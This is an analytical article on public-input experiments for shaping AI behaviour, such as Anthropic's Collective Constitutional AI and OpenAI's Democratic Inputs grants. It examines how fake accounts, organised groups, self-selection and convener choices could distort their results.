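# Fake participants, organised groups and representative sampling in public input experiments for AI

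## What are democratic input experiments for AI, and how can they be distorted?

A democratic input experiment is an attempt to let members of the public help decide how an AI system should behave. Participants usually write short rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's, or rank several answers to the same question. The company or ministry running the experiment then uses the results to train a model, revise a policy or prepare legislation. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and later. Much of this happens online, where one person can open many accounts and a campaign can send its members a link within minutes. How far the results should be trusted therefore depends on who took part and how the organisers established who the participants were.

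### Why a developer would ask the public

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often get requests that reasonable people would handle differently, such as requests to criticise a politician, give medical advice or present a disputed view. Training determines how the model responds, so someone at the developer has to choose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, at first had its own employees write the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of its 2023 experiment, conceded that this "highlights the outsized role we as developers play". A few months earlier, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had written in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), a call for grant applications, that no single person, company or country should dictate such decisions.

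*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on Anthropic's experiment, bases the case for public input on fairness. It follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who sees the task as finding principles that people widely consider fair, not discovering the true moral theory and programming it into a machine. One way to find such principles is to use a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, because people who dislike the outcome may still accept it. The argument therefore depends on the procedure being fair, and somebody who votes 200 times has an arbitrary advantage.

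In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) go further and want the most powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", because they think humanity should choose its own future. They concede that combining billions of wills into one decision requires a rule, and they take no firm position on which rule is right. Public input therefore still leaves plenty of discretion, much of it to the convener, the body that runs the process and chooses its participants, opening statements and moderation rules.

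Voters seem to like the idea of giving the public a say in AI, at least when a pollster asks about it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a survey of 1,502 registered US voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. The poll came from an interested party, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

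### How the answers reach a model

Public input can shape a model most directly through written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles called the "constitution". According to *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), the model first learns from answers revised in light of those principles. A grader model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and its choices guide further training. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on thousands of choices by paid raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts those opaque choices with a constitution that the public can read and debate.

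The public can write an AI's rules as well as read them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organisation, had 1,002 US adults propose and vote on short statements on Polis, an online platform. Anthropic then trained a small model on the result. For example, staff merged "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" with two similar statements into an instruction to choose the response that least encourages racism or sexism. Huang and colleagues believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced public input. Anthropic still writes the constitution for its main models. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe the January 2026 version as an 84-page attempt to instil the values that Anthropic wishes Claude to follow.

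OpenAI has used public answers to amend its published behaviour policy, the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. Their rankings agreed with those of a model applying the Spec about 80 per cent of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. This review makes it harder for both manipulators and the public to change the Spec.

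Governments can also use the answers as advice. In *Alignment Assemblies*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says its partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project began in May 2023 and that it expects the work to inform policymakers and developers. The cabinet was drafting a basic law on AI at the time. The Project uses "alignment assembly" to mean a public process that feeds people's views into AI development or policy. It presents the Anthropic experiment as a pilot of the same idea in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

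OpenAI's grant programme tested methods for gathering public input but did not change the rules for its models. In May 2023, the company offered ten grants of $100,000, each for a prototype process with at least 500 participants, and said the results would not be binding. Nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

None of these exercises gave the public the final decision, which limited the reward for cheating, but that reward could grow. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, calls the documents that encode a model's values the highest-leverage point in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced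 AI should develop. A quiet pilot with no binding force is weak evidence about how much cheating such an assembly would attract.

### One person with many accounts

OpenAI's 2023 call already listed manipulation by special interest groups among the dangers, and it asked applicants how they would deal with trolling and fake accounts. An earlier paper on fake identities, John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (Microsoft Research, 2002), distinguishes entities, the actual parties in a network, from identities, the names under which they appear. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges several identities. The paper describes computer networks that keep copies of a file on several machines for safety. If one machine poses as five, all five copies may be stored in the same place. In a public consultation, a Sybil is one of several identities that a single person or organisation controls and that the convener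 counts as separate people.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) point out in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* that voting is an easy target, since an attacker can create enough identities to outnumber the honest voters. Usually the attacker needs far fewer fake identities than there are honest voters. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule for a chatbot and split 600 to 400. If one member of the minority opens 201 extra accounts and votes with each, the minority wins 601 to 600. In general, the attacker needs one more extra account than the margin between the two sides, so overturning a vote of 510 to 490 would take only 21.

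Douceur's main result is that such attacks are practically always possible without a trusted central authority. He starts with how a party can learn about strangers it meets only through messages. It can rely on a trusted agency, run its own tests, or take the word of others it has already accepted.

Tests can only work by demanding something that one entity could not do alone. If an attacker has ten times the means (helpers, devices, software) of the weakest honest participant, any task that participant can pass will let through ten of the attacker's identities. The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise, as in a consultation that stays open for two weeks, the attacker can pass one test and then reuse the same resources under another name, with no upper limit.

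Vouching by existing participants does no better. If five accepted participants must vouch for each newcomer, five who collude can admit as many false accounts as they like. Even a lone attacker with modest resources can approach different groups of five at different times under different names. If 1,000 honest participants do not coordinate their checks, they would let in up to 200 of that attacker's identities.

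Douceur stated conditions that would limit the attacker: all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone checks every identity simultaneously, and more parties must vouch for an identity than there are dishonest parties in the system. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

One way around this result is to rely on an authority, which can be a population register, a telephone operator or a survey company. Douceur warned that designers often do this without noticing. A convener that hires a survey company to find participants is relying on that company to check identities, even if nobody thought of it that way. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that the authority must itself ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no method for that.

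### Distortions that fake accounts do not explain

Automated respondents are programs that answer in place of people. They often occur together with Sybils, but either can occur alone. One person can create Sybils by filling in 50 questionnaires by hand, and a survey-taker with a single genuine account can collect the fee for answers written by a chatbot. In the second case, the number of participants is correct, but that person's opinion is missing. Reading the answers will not always show whether a person wrote them. In its trial runs, Anthropic received statements such as "I don't know if you're going on vacation but you know I", which it attributed to confused people; a current language model would produce something far more plausible. The Star's *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024) reported that OpenAI's team for public input had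 discussed ways of telling humans from AI bots but had no concrete plans to integrate Worldcoin, a digital identity project.

Brigading involves real people, each with one identity, who join a process in an organised way to steer its result. For example, an association might email its members a link and a list of recommended votes. If 201 of them follow the recommendations, they reverse the 600 to 400 vote just as the false accounts did, and all of them would pass an identity check. Whether this is wrong is debatable, since turning out supporters is ordinary politics in an election. But in an election the whole electorate is invited and told the date, whereas a mailing list can supply most of the voters in a consultation that few people have heard of.

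Self-selection skews results without anyone planning it, because people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went with greater support for how AI models behave. Gold's poll suggests why the problem could be severe. If AI comes last among voters' concerns, people who volunteer an evening to discuss chatbot rules are already unusual.

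### Where a convener can act

A convener can intervene when it recruits participants, verifies them, or weights their answers. The table shows how the main measures apply to the four problems.

| Measure | Sybils | Automated respondents | Brigading | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting: invite people by lot | Strong, if the list has one entry per person | Partial: an invited person can still use a chatbot | Strong: a group cannot send its members | Partial: some decline |
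| Verifying: one account per person | Strong, if the check holds | Partial: one bot per person | None | None, or harmful if the check deters some groups |
| Verifying: a human is answering | Weak against someone who types every answer | Strong, if the check holds | None | None |
| Weighting: match the population | None if attackers lie about themselves | None if the stated traits are false | Only on the traits used | Only on the traits used |

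A sampling frame is the list from which the convener draws participants, such as a register or a set of phone numbers. Open participation has no frame because anyone with the link may join. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys for pay. Its frame is the panel company's membership list, which includes only people who chose to join.

A convener can fill the places with a stratified random sample or a quota sample. Suppose a region holds 12 per cent of a country's adults and the process has 1,000 places. For a stratified random sample, the convener draws names by lot from the region's part of the register until 120 people have agreed to come. For a quota sample, it accepts volunteers from the region until it has 120. A table of participants would show 12 per cent from the region in either case. But an outsider could get into the quota sample by volunteering early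 and falsely claiming to live in the region, which wouldn't work with the random sample because chance decides whom the convener approaches.

Researchers often call samples of volunteers "representative". *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in language models, used a "standard representative sample" from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched US statistics on sex, age and ethnicity. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 23,404 people from the same platform at £9 an hour and spread them over 22 demographic groups. They called this stratified sampling, but filling groups with paid volunteers is quota sampling. A sample that matches the population on age or ethnicity may still differ from it on other traits, and researchers don't usually match on enthusiasm for AI.

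Some processes also have a smaller committee that decides what to do with the public's suggestions, and how its members are recruited may matter most. Beltoft and colleagues simulated such a process for a national AI constitution, using Denmark as an example, and found that the text stayed stable even when half the citizens were malevolent. However, they assumed that well-meaning people held 75 per cent of the committee's seats. A lottery among those citizens would give well-meaning people about half the seats, so the result depends on a selection method that picks them much more often than chance would.

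Werthenbach and Pouwelse note that admission controls against Sybils (false accounts) often add friction or depend on invitations, and that people adopt such systems more slowly. In a public consultation, the friction would most affect people without the right document or device, so a stricter check against false accounts can worsen self-selection.

Weighting comes last, after people have answered. If young men make up 5 per cent of respondents and 10 per cent of the population, the convener can count each of them twice. A fake account registered as a young man then also counts twice. Researchers can apply the same correction to existing data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) re-sampled human ratings so that the raters resembled US adults. An AI judge ranked the models trained in this way above one trained on the full pool of raters. The judge based its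 ranking on a constitution that a sample of US adults had helped to write, so the comparison favoured models tuned to Americans.

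## Whom did OpenAI's grant projects reach, and how were they recruited?

The ten teams that won OpenAI's grants in 2023 recruited participants in very different ways. Some bought samples from Prolific, a paid research platform. Others sent invitations through newsletters and professional contacts, or recruited from a single community, such as artists in Africa. The teams reported very little about checking who their participants were, so how well their results represent "the public" depends mostly on where they recruited.

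OpenAI chose the ten grant recipients from nearly 1,000 applicants. In its call for proposals, it had warned of manipulation by special interest groups, neglect of minority or majority groups, poorly informed participants, and "participation washing", which means consulting people for show. OpenAI reviewed applications on eight factors, including measures against trolling and fake accounts, but the call set no standard for those measures.

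Other conditions in the call probably did more to shape recruitment. Each team had to engage at least 500 people, OpenAI preferred processes that could run online, and the timetable left 14 weeks between the choice of winners and the final public report. A team can hardly draw names from a population register, write to them and wait for replies on that schedule, but it can recruit 500 people through a panel company.

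### Samples from a paid panel

Collective Dialogues is the most fully documented of the projects. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three runs of a process for drafting rules for AI assistants, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. The team used Prolific to recruit 1,500 Americans for the first run and 1,600 for each of the others, in samples balanced to match the US census. It paid participants $12 to $15 an hour, and about 90 per cent finished. A run took two weeks and cost around $10,000.

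Each run began with 250 to 300 people, who wrote answers on the discussion platform Remesh and voted on one another's. OpenAI's model GPT-4 turned the most widely accepted answers into 30 or 40 draft clauses, from which the organisers picked between 7 and 15. Experts whom the organisers knew personally revised the text. In a second session, a similar number of people commented on it, and 1,000 people voted on the final version, which won between 75 and 81 per cent support.

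To find the most widely accepted answers, the team scored each one by the percentage who agreed with it in the demographic group that liked it least. If 80 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women agree with an answer, its score is 55. A majority therefore cannot outvote a group that objects. But Konya and colleagues concede that the group that agrees least dominates the score, whatever its size, and participants report their own demographic traits.

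Suppose 1,000 people take part, 100 of them belong to a religious minority, and 75 per cent of every group supports an answer. An attacker then registers 50 fake accounts as members of the minority and uses them to vote against the answer. Agreement in that group falls to 75 out of 150, so the score drops from 75 to 50, although overall support only falls to 71 per cent. On Prolific, the attacker would first have to get the 50 accounts into the sample, so the defence depends on the company's own checks.

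Democratic Fine-Tuning, a project of the Meaning Alignment Institute, also recruited through Prolific. Its sample of 500 people matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation, according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Each participant chose one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about abortion, and told a chatbot what it should consider in its reply. The chatbot kept asking questions until it could write down a value the person recognised as their own. Participants then read three short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The team linked the two values if a majority agreed that the person had.

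The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The team picked the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. A value scores highly if people judged it wiser than other high-scoring values, so some votes count more than others.

The team argued that a value rooted in someone's own choices is harder to fake than a slogan. As evidence, it reported that people who had opened with ideological statements felt just as well represented at the end as everyone else. That measures satisfaction among sincere participants, and the team explicitly left defences against malicious ones for later work. Each link also received few judgments. With three from each of 500 people, the average was at most 15 per link. If ten people had approved a link and five had not, five more accounts voting no would have removed it. The software chose stories close to the value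 each person had just described, so an attacker could probably have reached a particular link by claiming to hold the right value.

The Harvard project Generative Social Choice published a detailed trial only after the programme had ended. The current version of its paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2023), describes two surveys on abortion from August 2024, each with 100 US residents recruited through Prolific and matched on gender and on voting in the 2020 presidential election. The method produces a short list of statements, five in this case, each meant to represent a fifth of the participants. A language model reads the first group's answers and writes a statement that a fifth of them should rate highly, then those people are set aside and the step is repeated for the rest. The researchers then assigned each person in the second group to one of the five statements, and 84 of the 100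 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

The formal guarantee covers any fifth of the participants. There must be no statement that they all rate at or above some level while each rates their assigned statement below that level. This protects minorities, but it also means that an attacker needs only a fifth of the accounts to claim one of the five statements. If there are 100 honest participants, 25 false accounts make up exactly a fifth of the total.

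The researchers looked for automated respondents and removed a few people who had submitted answers written by a language model or had made almost no effort. They also warned that the method needs better protection against participants who write instructions to the model instead of an opinion. As a safeguard, they proposed letting participants vote on the list alongside their own statements. The vote would expose a manipulated model, but fake accounts could also take part in it.

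Deliberation at Scale, a mainly Dutch project, put people into video calls of three or four, with a chatbot as moderator. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, report that the participants came from a representative sample and that the team assigned them to groups at random. Random assignment spreads the members of an organised faction across groups. If a tenth of the participants belong to one faction, about a third of four-person groups will include at least one member, but fewer than one in 250 will include three or more. Live calls also make it hard for one person to appear under several names if the calls take place at the same time.

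### Invitations through networks and communities

Recursive Public recruited without a panel. Its organisers were the British think tank Chatham House, the research organisation AI Objectives Institute, and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic group that has run online consultations for a decade. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, list an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212. These add up to 1,067, but they put participation in the online consultations at "700+" and do not explain the difference.

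The team recruited the international group through a website, social media, direct emails and newsletters, including those of the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders and Effective Altruism London, and encouraged people to pass the invitation on. Members came from 52 countries, but 52 per cent were in the UK, about 65 per cent were men, and 52 per cent worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend this openness. vTaiwan tries to include everyone with a stake in the discussion, as it did with taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers when Taiwan debated Uber, and does not aim for a representative sample of the population. This approach works well for collecting arguments but makes percentages hard to interpret. The participants reached at least 70 per cent agreement on 307 of 389 statements about priorities for AI governance, but half of them already worked in or around AI.

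Small numbers of votes also decided which statements the team analysed further. A statement needed more than five votes, with at least 75 per cent on the same side. One of the most popular, on the need for education about generative AI, had 77 votes in favour and 3 against. If 23 more people had followed a link and voted no, it would have fallen below the 75 per cent threshold. The Taiwanese group added a face-to-face meeting of about 40 people, where an organised voting campaign would have been easier to notice.

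Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held more than a dozen consultations between September and November 2023, online and in person, with people from various sectors and all over the country. A chatbot moderated some sessions and a person moderated others. Participants found the human-led sessions more engaging and trustworthy.

Inclusive.AI, from the University of Illinois, sought out people with disabilities in the US and people from the Global South, whom a general sample would barely include. Moats and Ganguly note that it compared ranked voting with quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same option costs more. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) reports 114 participants in an Inclusive.AI study of these voting methods. It is unclear whether this was the study that OpenAI funded, but if it was, the study fell far short of 500 participants.

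The table lists the ten projects. "Not reported" means that the detail is not in the accounts cited in this section. There is no column for whether a team itself checked that each participant was a separate person, because this was not reported for any project.

| Project | Participants | Channel | How answers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | 4,700 Americans in three runs | Prolific, balanced to the census | Lowest agreement in any demographic group, then a final vote | Konya and colleagues |
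| Democratic Fine-Tuning | 500 Americans | Prolific, matched on age, sex and politics | PageRank over judgments of which value is wiser | *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* |
| Generative Social Choice | 2023: not reported; 2024: two groups of 100 US residents | 2024: Prolific, matched on gender and past vote | Five statements, one for each fifth of participants | *Generative Social Choice* |
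| Recursive Public | 1,067 in three groups; "700+" online | Newsletters, social media, personal networks | Share of votes on each statement | Devine and colleagues |
| Deliberation at Scale | "Representative sample", number not reported | Not reported | Small groups agreed on principles | Moats and Ganguly |
| Inclusive.AI | People with disabilities in the US, people from the Global South; number not reported | Not reported | Ranked and quadratic voting | Moats and Ganguly |
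| Energize.AI's Aligned | Not reported | Not reported | Support across opposed groups | OpenAI |
| Rappler | People from across the Philippines, number not reported | Online and in-person consultations | Not reported | Rappler |
| Case Law | Experts in workshops, number not reported | Not reported | Judgments on individual cases | OpenAI |
| Ubuntu-AI | African artists, number not reported | A platform that pays them for their work | Not reported | OpenAI |

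### What OpenAI learned about the samples

In January 2024, OpenAI published its lessons from the programme. One was that some teams had noticed optimism about AI among people recruited online. Collective Dialogues had measured this optimism by comparing its participants with respondents to a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. The figures below come from the final vote on medical advice.

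| View of AI | US public (Pew) | Participants | Share of this group supporting the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

The sample matched the country fairly well on age, gender and party, but it had three times the share of enthusiasts and half the share of worried people that Pew had found. Support in the sample was 75 per cent. Weighting the three groups by Pew's shares, scaled up from 98 to 100 per cent, lowers it to about 66 per cent. Konya and colleagues estimated that true support could be up to 10 points lower, assuming that Pew was right, that opinion had not changed since, and that no other skew mattered. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have had the same surplus of enthusiasts.

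The skew also undermines one of the team's main claims, that the policy had at least 70 per cent support in every demographic group. Those groups did not include any based on attitude to AI. If they had, the lowest figure would have been 54 per cent, in a group that makes up half the country.

Members of the same team took account of this skew in a follow-up, *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024). They asked about 600 Americans from Prolific to set goals for how a chatbot should handle questions about mental health, and left the detailed rules to experts. Again 29 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI, but this time the researchers included excitement about AI among the groupings they used to check support. Each goal had the support of at least 92 per cent of every group. One goal was that the user should avoid impulsive actions, which few people would oppose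 whatever they think of AI, and the skew distorts results more when the question is contested.

OpenAI also reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide, the gap between people with good access to digital technology and people without it. Researchers call it a coverage problem when some people have no chance of getting into the sample. The resulting error is the share of the population left out multiplied by the difference between their views and everyone else's. If a fifth of a country is out of reach, and 40 per cent of those people support a rule that 70 per cent of the others support, the sample will show 70 per cent support when the true figure is 64 per cent. Weighting can correct this only if some participants think like the people who are missing.

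Even when a project reached people, it did not always record their opinions accurately. Rappler found that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription software, made errors in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon that significantly changed what participants had said.

According to OpenAI, many teams found that public views changed often, even from one day to the next. A company that trains a model on answers collected months earlier may therefore be using opinions that people no longer hold. Some of the change may have been chance, since two random samples of 300 people from an unchanged population can easily differ by as much as 8 percentage points. Some came from the exercises themselves. In the Collective Dialogues sessions where the team tested for this, more people supported a policy after going through its clauses one by one than before. People who have read and discussed the organisers' material no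 longer represent a public that has not, even if the organisers chose them at random.

Unstable opinion also makes manipulation harder to spot. An overnight jump of ten points in support for a rule suggests a campaign if support normally varies by only a point or two, but it gives the organisers no warning if swings that large are common.

### What OpenAI did with the results

OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team in January 2024 to build public input into its models. In a talk that April, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said OpenAI was incorporating several of the grant prototypes into its development and deployment processes. But several of the grant teams that Moats and Ganguly interviewed felt the company was not very interested in the results, though they praised it for not interfering.

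The clearest effect on OpenAI's rules came in 2025, when the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers and then amended its Model Spec. The grant teams had mostly worked within one country, and at OpenAI's demonstration day in September 2023 the Collective Dialogues team called global representation a hard problem that it was leaving for later. The 2025 exercise was a small step towards global representation. If its participants were spread evenly, each country would have had about 53. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and 27 coordinated accounts would form a majority of it.

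*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey of the field, concludes that efforts to democratise AI alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted", although the major companies have explored them. The changes to the Model Spec are a partial exception, but OpenAI still made the final decision. None of these exercises bound the company, although its 2023 call added the qualifier "at least for now".

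To control a pilot's result, an attacker would therefore have needed to get dozens of accounts onto Prolific or into a Polis discussion, and the result would have been only a recommendation that OpenAI was free to ignore. The teams' reports don't mention any such attack. They also don't mention looking for one, apart from the few answers that Generative Social Choice discarded.

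## How did Anthropic choose, screen and count its thousand participants?

Anthropic published much more than OpenAI's grant teams did about how it recruited and filtered participants. After Collective Constitutional AI, its 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, it released the screening questions, the opening statements, the moderation criteria and a list of the statements it had merged. The process would have been hard for outsiders to flood, but the organisers decided who could take part and which statements people could vote on.

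### Recruitment through a survey company

Huang and colleagues considered advertising on social media, publishing op-eds and writing to their own contacts. They also considered snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know, starting with groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They settled on a representative sample of the US population as a "reasonable and manageable first step". This choice made manipulation much harder, though they did not give that as a reason. An advert could have opened the process to anyone who saw the link, and a snowball sample would have let a determined group bring in its own members.

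PureSpectrum, a survey company the team had worked with before, supplied the participants. The final sample was 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues describe no random draw, so in practice this was a quota sample. They could not match on race because they relied on the demographic data that PureSpectrum tracked, so the quotas would not have corrected any shortage of Black or Hispanic people in the company's pool. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the sample only "roughly representative", while the Collective Intelligence Project called it "a representative group of 1,000 Americans".

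The team collected no names and knew participants only by a random ID, so it relied on PureSpectrum to make sure each participant was a separate person.

Anthropic's team used demographic quotas to select participants but, citing privacy, chose not to use demographic data when analysing their votes. This removed one weakness of Collective Dialogues, where a few accounts posing as members of a small minority could block a statement. Lying about demographics might still have got an account into Anthropic's sample, but its votes would have counted the same as anyone else's.

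### The two screening questions

PureSpectrum's recruits first had to answer two multiple-choice questions, one about the topics they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and the other about the news articles they had read in the last four months. Both questions listed "Generative AI/Chat GPT" among options such as TikTok, food and music, which made it harder to guess what the researchers were looking for. Only people who chose the AI option both times could take part.

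Anthropic added the screening questions after its pilots drew poor submissions, which did not improve when the team tried other ways of explaining the topic. In their blog post, Huang and colleagues attribute the poor submissions to confused participants writing off-topic statements. In the paper's appendix, they say that unscreened pilots were more likely to attract "spammy submissions".

The questions screen out confused people better than spammers. Someone who has never heard of generative AI will probably answer honestly and be turned away. Someone clicking at random would pass one time in 30 if each question allowed only one answer, since the first had five options and the second had six. If people could tick several answers, anyone who ticked every topic would pass.

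Huang and colleagues say the screening questions were meant to filter out people with no familiarity with generative AI, but the questions also excluded many people who were familiar with it. Someone who used ChatGPT every day but never read about it in the news would have failed, as would someone who followed the news about it but had nobody to discuss it with.

The team assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, citing a Pew survey from March 2023 in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But a filter that admitted all of them would still have excluded about two-fifths of Americans. The team's filter was also much stricter, because it required people to have recently both read about generative AI and discussed it. The share who could pass was therefore probably well below 58 per cent, although awareness may have grown by the time Anthropic recruited.

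The filter therefore created a coverage problem like the one the digital divide caused for OpenAI's grant teams, except that it may well have excluded more than half the country. Matching on age or income does not correct this, because the young people in the sample are still those who talk about AI with their friends. The direction of the bias is also unclear, since both enthusiasts and worried people follow the news about AI. Collective Dialogues could estimate its skew by comparing its participants' attitudes to AI with Pew's, but Huang and colleagues report no such comparison.

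The sample is therefore best described as American adults who had recently read and talked about generative AI, matched to the country on four traits. Asking only them is defensible, since a vote on how a chatbot should behave means little from somebody who does not know what a chatbot is. But chatbots will affect other adults too, and their views may change once they learn more. Huang and colleagues recommend a more extensive educational component for communities with little exposure to AI. They also say they want to avoid strong claims that their participants represent the will of the whole US public.

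### Thirty votes, then a moderator

Participants saw proposed rules one at a time and could agree, disagree or pass. Standard Polis lets people add statements whenever they like. Anthropic's version required them to vote on 30 statements first, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30. The first participants could therefore add statements after voting on the 21 "seed" statements the team had supplied as examples. According to Huang and colleagues, the rule helped reduce duplicates and nonsense.

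The thirty-vote rule was easy for a determined person to meet. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session and that the median first session lasted about four minutes. Thirty votes would therefore take a person roughly four minutes per account, and automating them would take almost no effort. The rule discourages people who would otherwise type something silly and leave, but it would hardly slow down an organised group whose members were already in the sample.

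The participants wrote 1,127 statements, an average of more than one each. Gelauff's collection had fewer than 0.4 statements per participant, even counting those written by conveners. The Collective Intelligence Project screened the statements alone, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set in advance. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and others that were about product features instead of values. Where it could, it rewrote a statement instead of removing it. For example, it changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users."

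Moderation removed about 76 per cent of the statements, leaving 275. That is a high share, since Gelauff found that the median convener rejected 14 per cent of participants' statements in conversations where people voted on nearly every available statement, and 30 per cent in more open-ended ones.

How much opinion was lost depends on why the moderators removed the statements, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many were removed for each reason. Deleting the fifth copy of "AI should not lie" loses very little. But the moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything, so participants never got to say whether they wanted a chatbot to do that.

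### How many people took part?

Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants and 38,252 votes. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, and the two published groups have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the reported number of participants. According to the blog post, the group sizes come from the raw data, before the team removed "invalid participants and comments". The paper gives the same sizes without that explanation.

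The team must therefore have removed at least 92 participants, about 8 per cent of those in the groups. The true number may be higher because, as Gelauff explains, Polis normally leaves people out of the groups unless they have cast at least seven votes or voted on every statement. The reported average of 34 votes per person does not settle how many were removed. With 1,002 participants, the average should be 38. An average of 34 would fit about 1,125 people, which could be the total before cleaning. But dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements also gives 34, so the team may have divided by statements instead of participants by mistake.

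The blog post, paper and appendix do not define "invalid" or state how many people the team removed. Anthropic posted its code and the data from before and after cleaning in a public repository, so other researchers can look for the rule there. The published accounts contain no evidence that the removed participants were bots. They could have been people who gave up early, or the team's test accounts. Polis also identifies participants by a browser cookie, so an honest person who clears cookies or changes device may appear twice.

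The definition matters because the team used the opinion groups to choose the winning statements. If all 92 had belonged to the smaller group, they would have made up 24 per cent of it, and removing them could have changed that group's verdict on a statement, even though they were a small part of the whole sample.

### How merging and the cut-off limited repetition

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies the estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group. It then worked down the list until it had 95 different ideas, the number it had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score included was 0.723. Two people independently split the statements into ideas, and three people independently merged similar ones, then resolved their differences by discussion. Each remaining statement became an instruction beginning "Choose the response that...",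 and the finished text had 75 principles.

These steps left participants with little to gain from repetition. Suppose 40 participants had submitted the same popular demand in slightly different words, and the moderator had accepted all 40 versions. If the cut-off had been 95 statements, those versions could have taken 40 of the 95 places. Because the team counted ideas instead, they would have taken only one. Merging also affected training, because 40 principles with the same meaning would have come up far more often than one.

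Merging similar statements gave imperfect protection because people had to judge which ones expressed the same idea. About a dozen statements on honesty and accuracy became eight principles, including separate ones on telling the truth, sticking to facts and avoiding misinformation. Merging would not have reduced the influence of a group that submitted 40 different ideas, and it does not prevent coordinated voting. The 38,252 votes average at most about 139 per statement left after moderation, so scores typically rested on far fewer people than the 1,002 reported participants.

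Merging also discards information about honest participants. If 200 people independently wrote that the AI should be unbiased, their idea counted no more than an idea from one person. Huang and colleagues concede that keeping duplicates would in some ways have better preserved majority opinion, and they were unsure they had chosen correctly. Their main technical reason for merging was that they did not know how training would work with a long, repetitive constitution.

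Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

### The convener's power over a sampled process

Sampling prevents an outside group from sending in its members, but it does not restrain the convener. Anthropic and its partner had the usual control over participants, seed statements and moderation, and they also chose the screening questions and the number of ideas to keep. Gelauff notes that Polis does not notify participants when a convener rejects something they wrote.

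Huang and colleagues think their seed statements probably made no material difference, because there were 275 statements and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. Comparing the published list of seeds with the final constitution gives some reason to doubt this. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the constitution in nearly the same words, sometimes merged with similar statements from participants. Five of those nine were inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, so part of the roughly 50 per cent overlap between the company's constitution and the public's came from the company.

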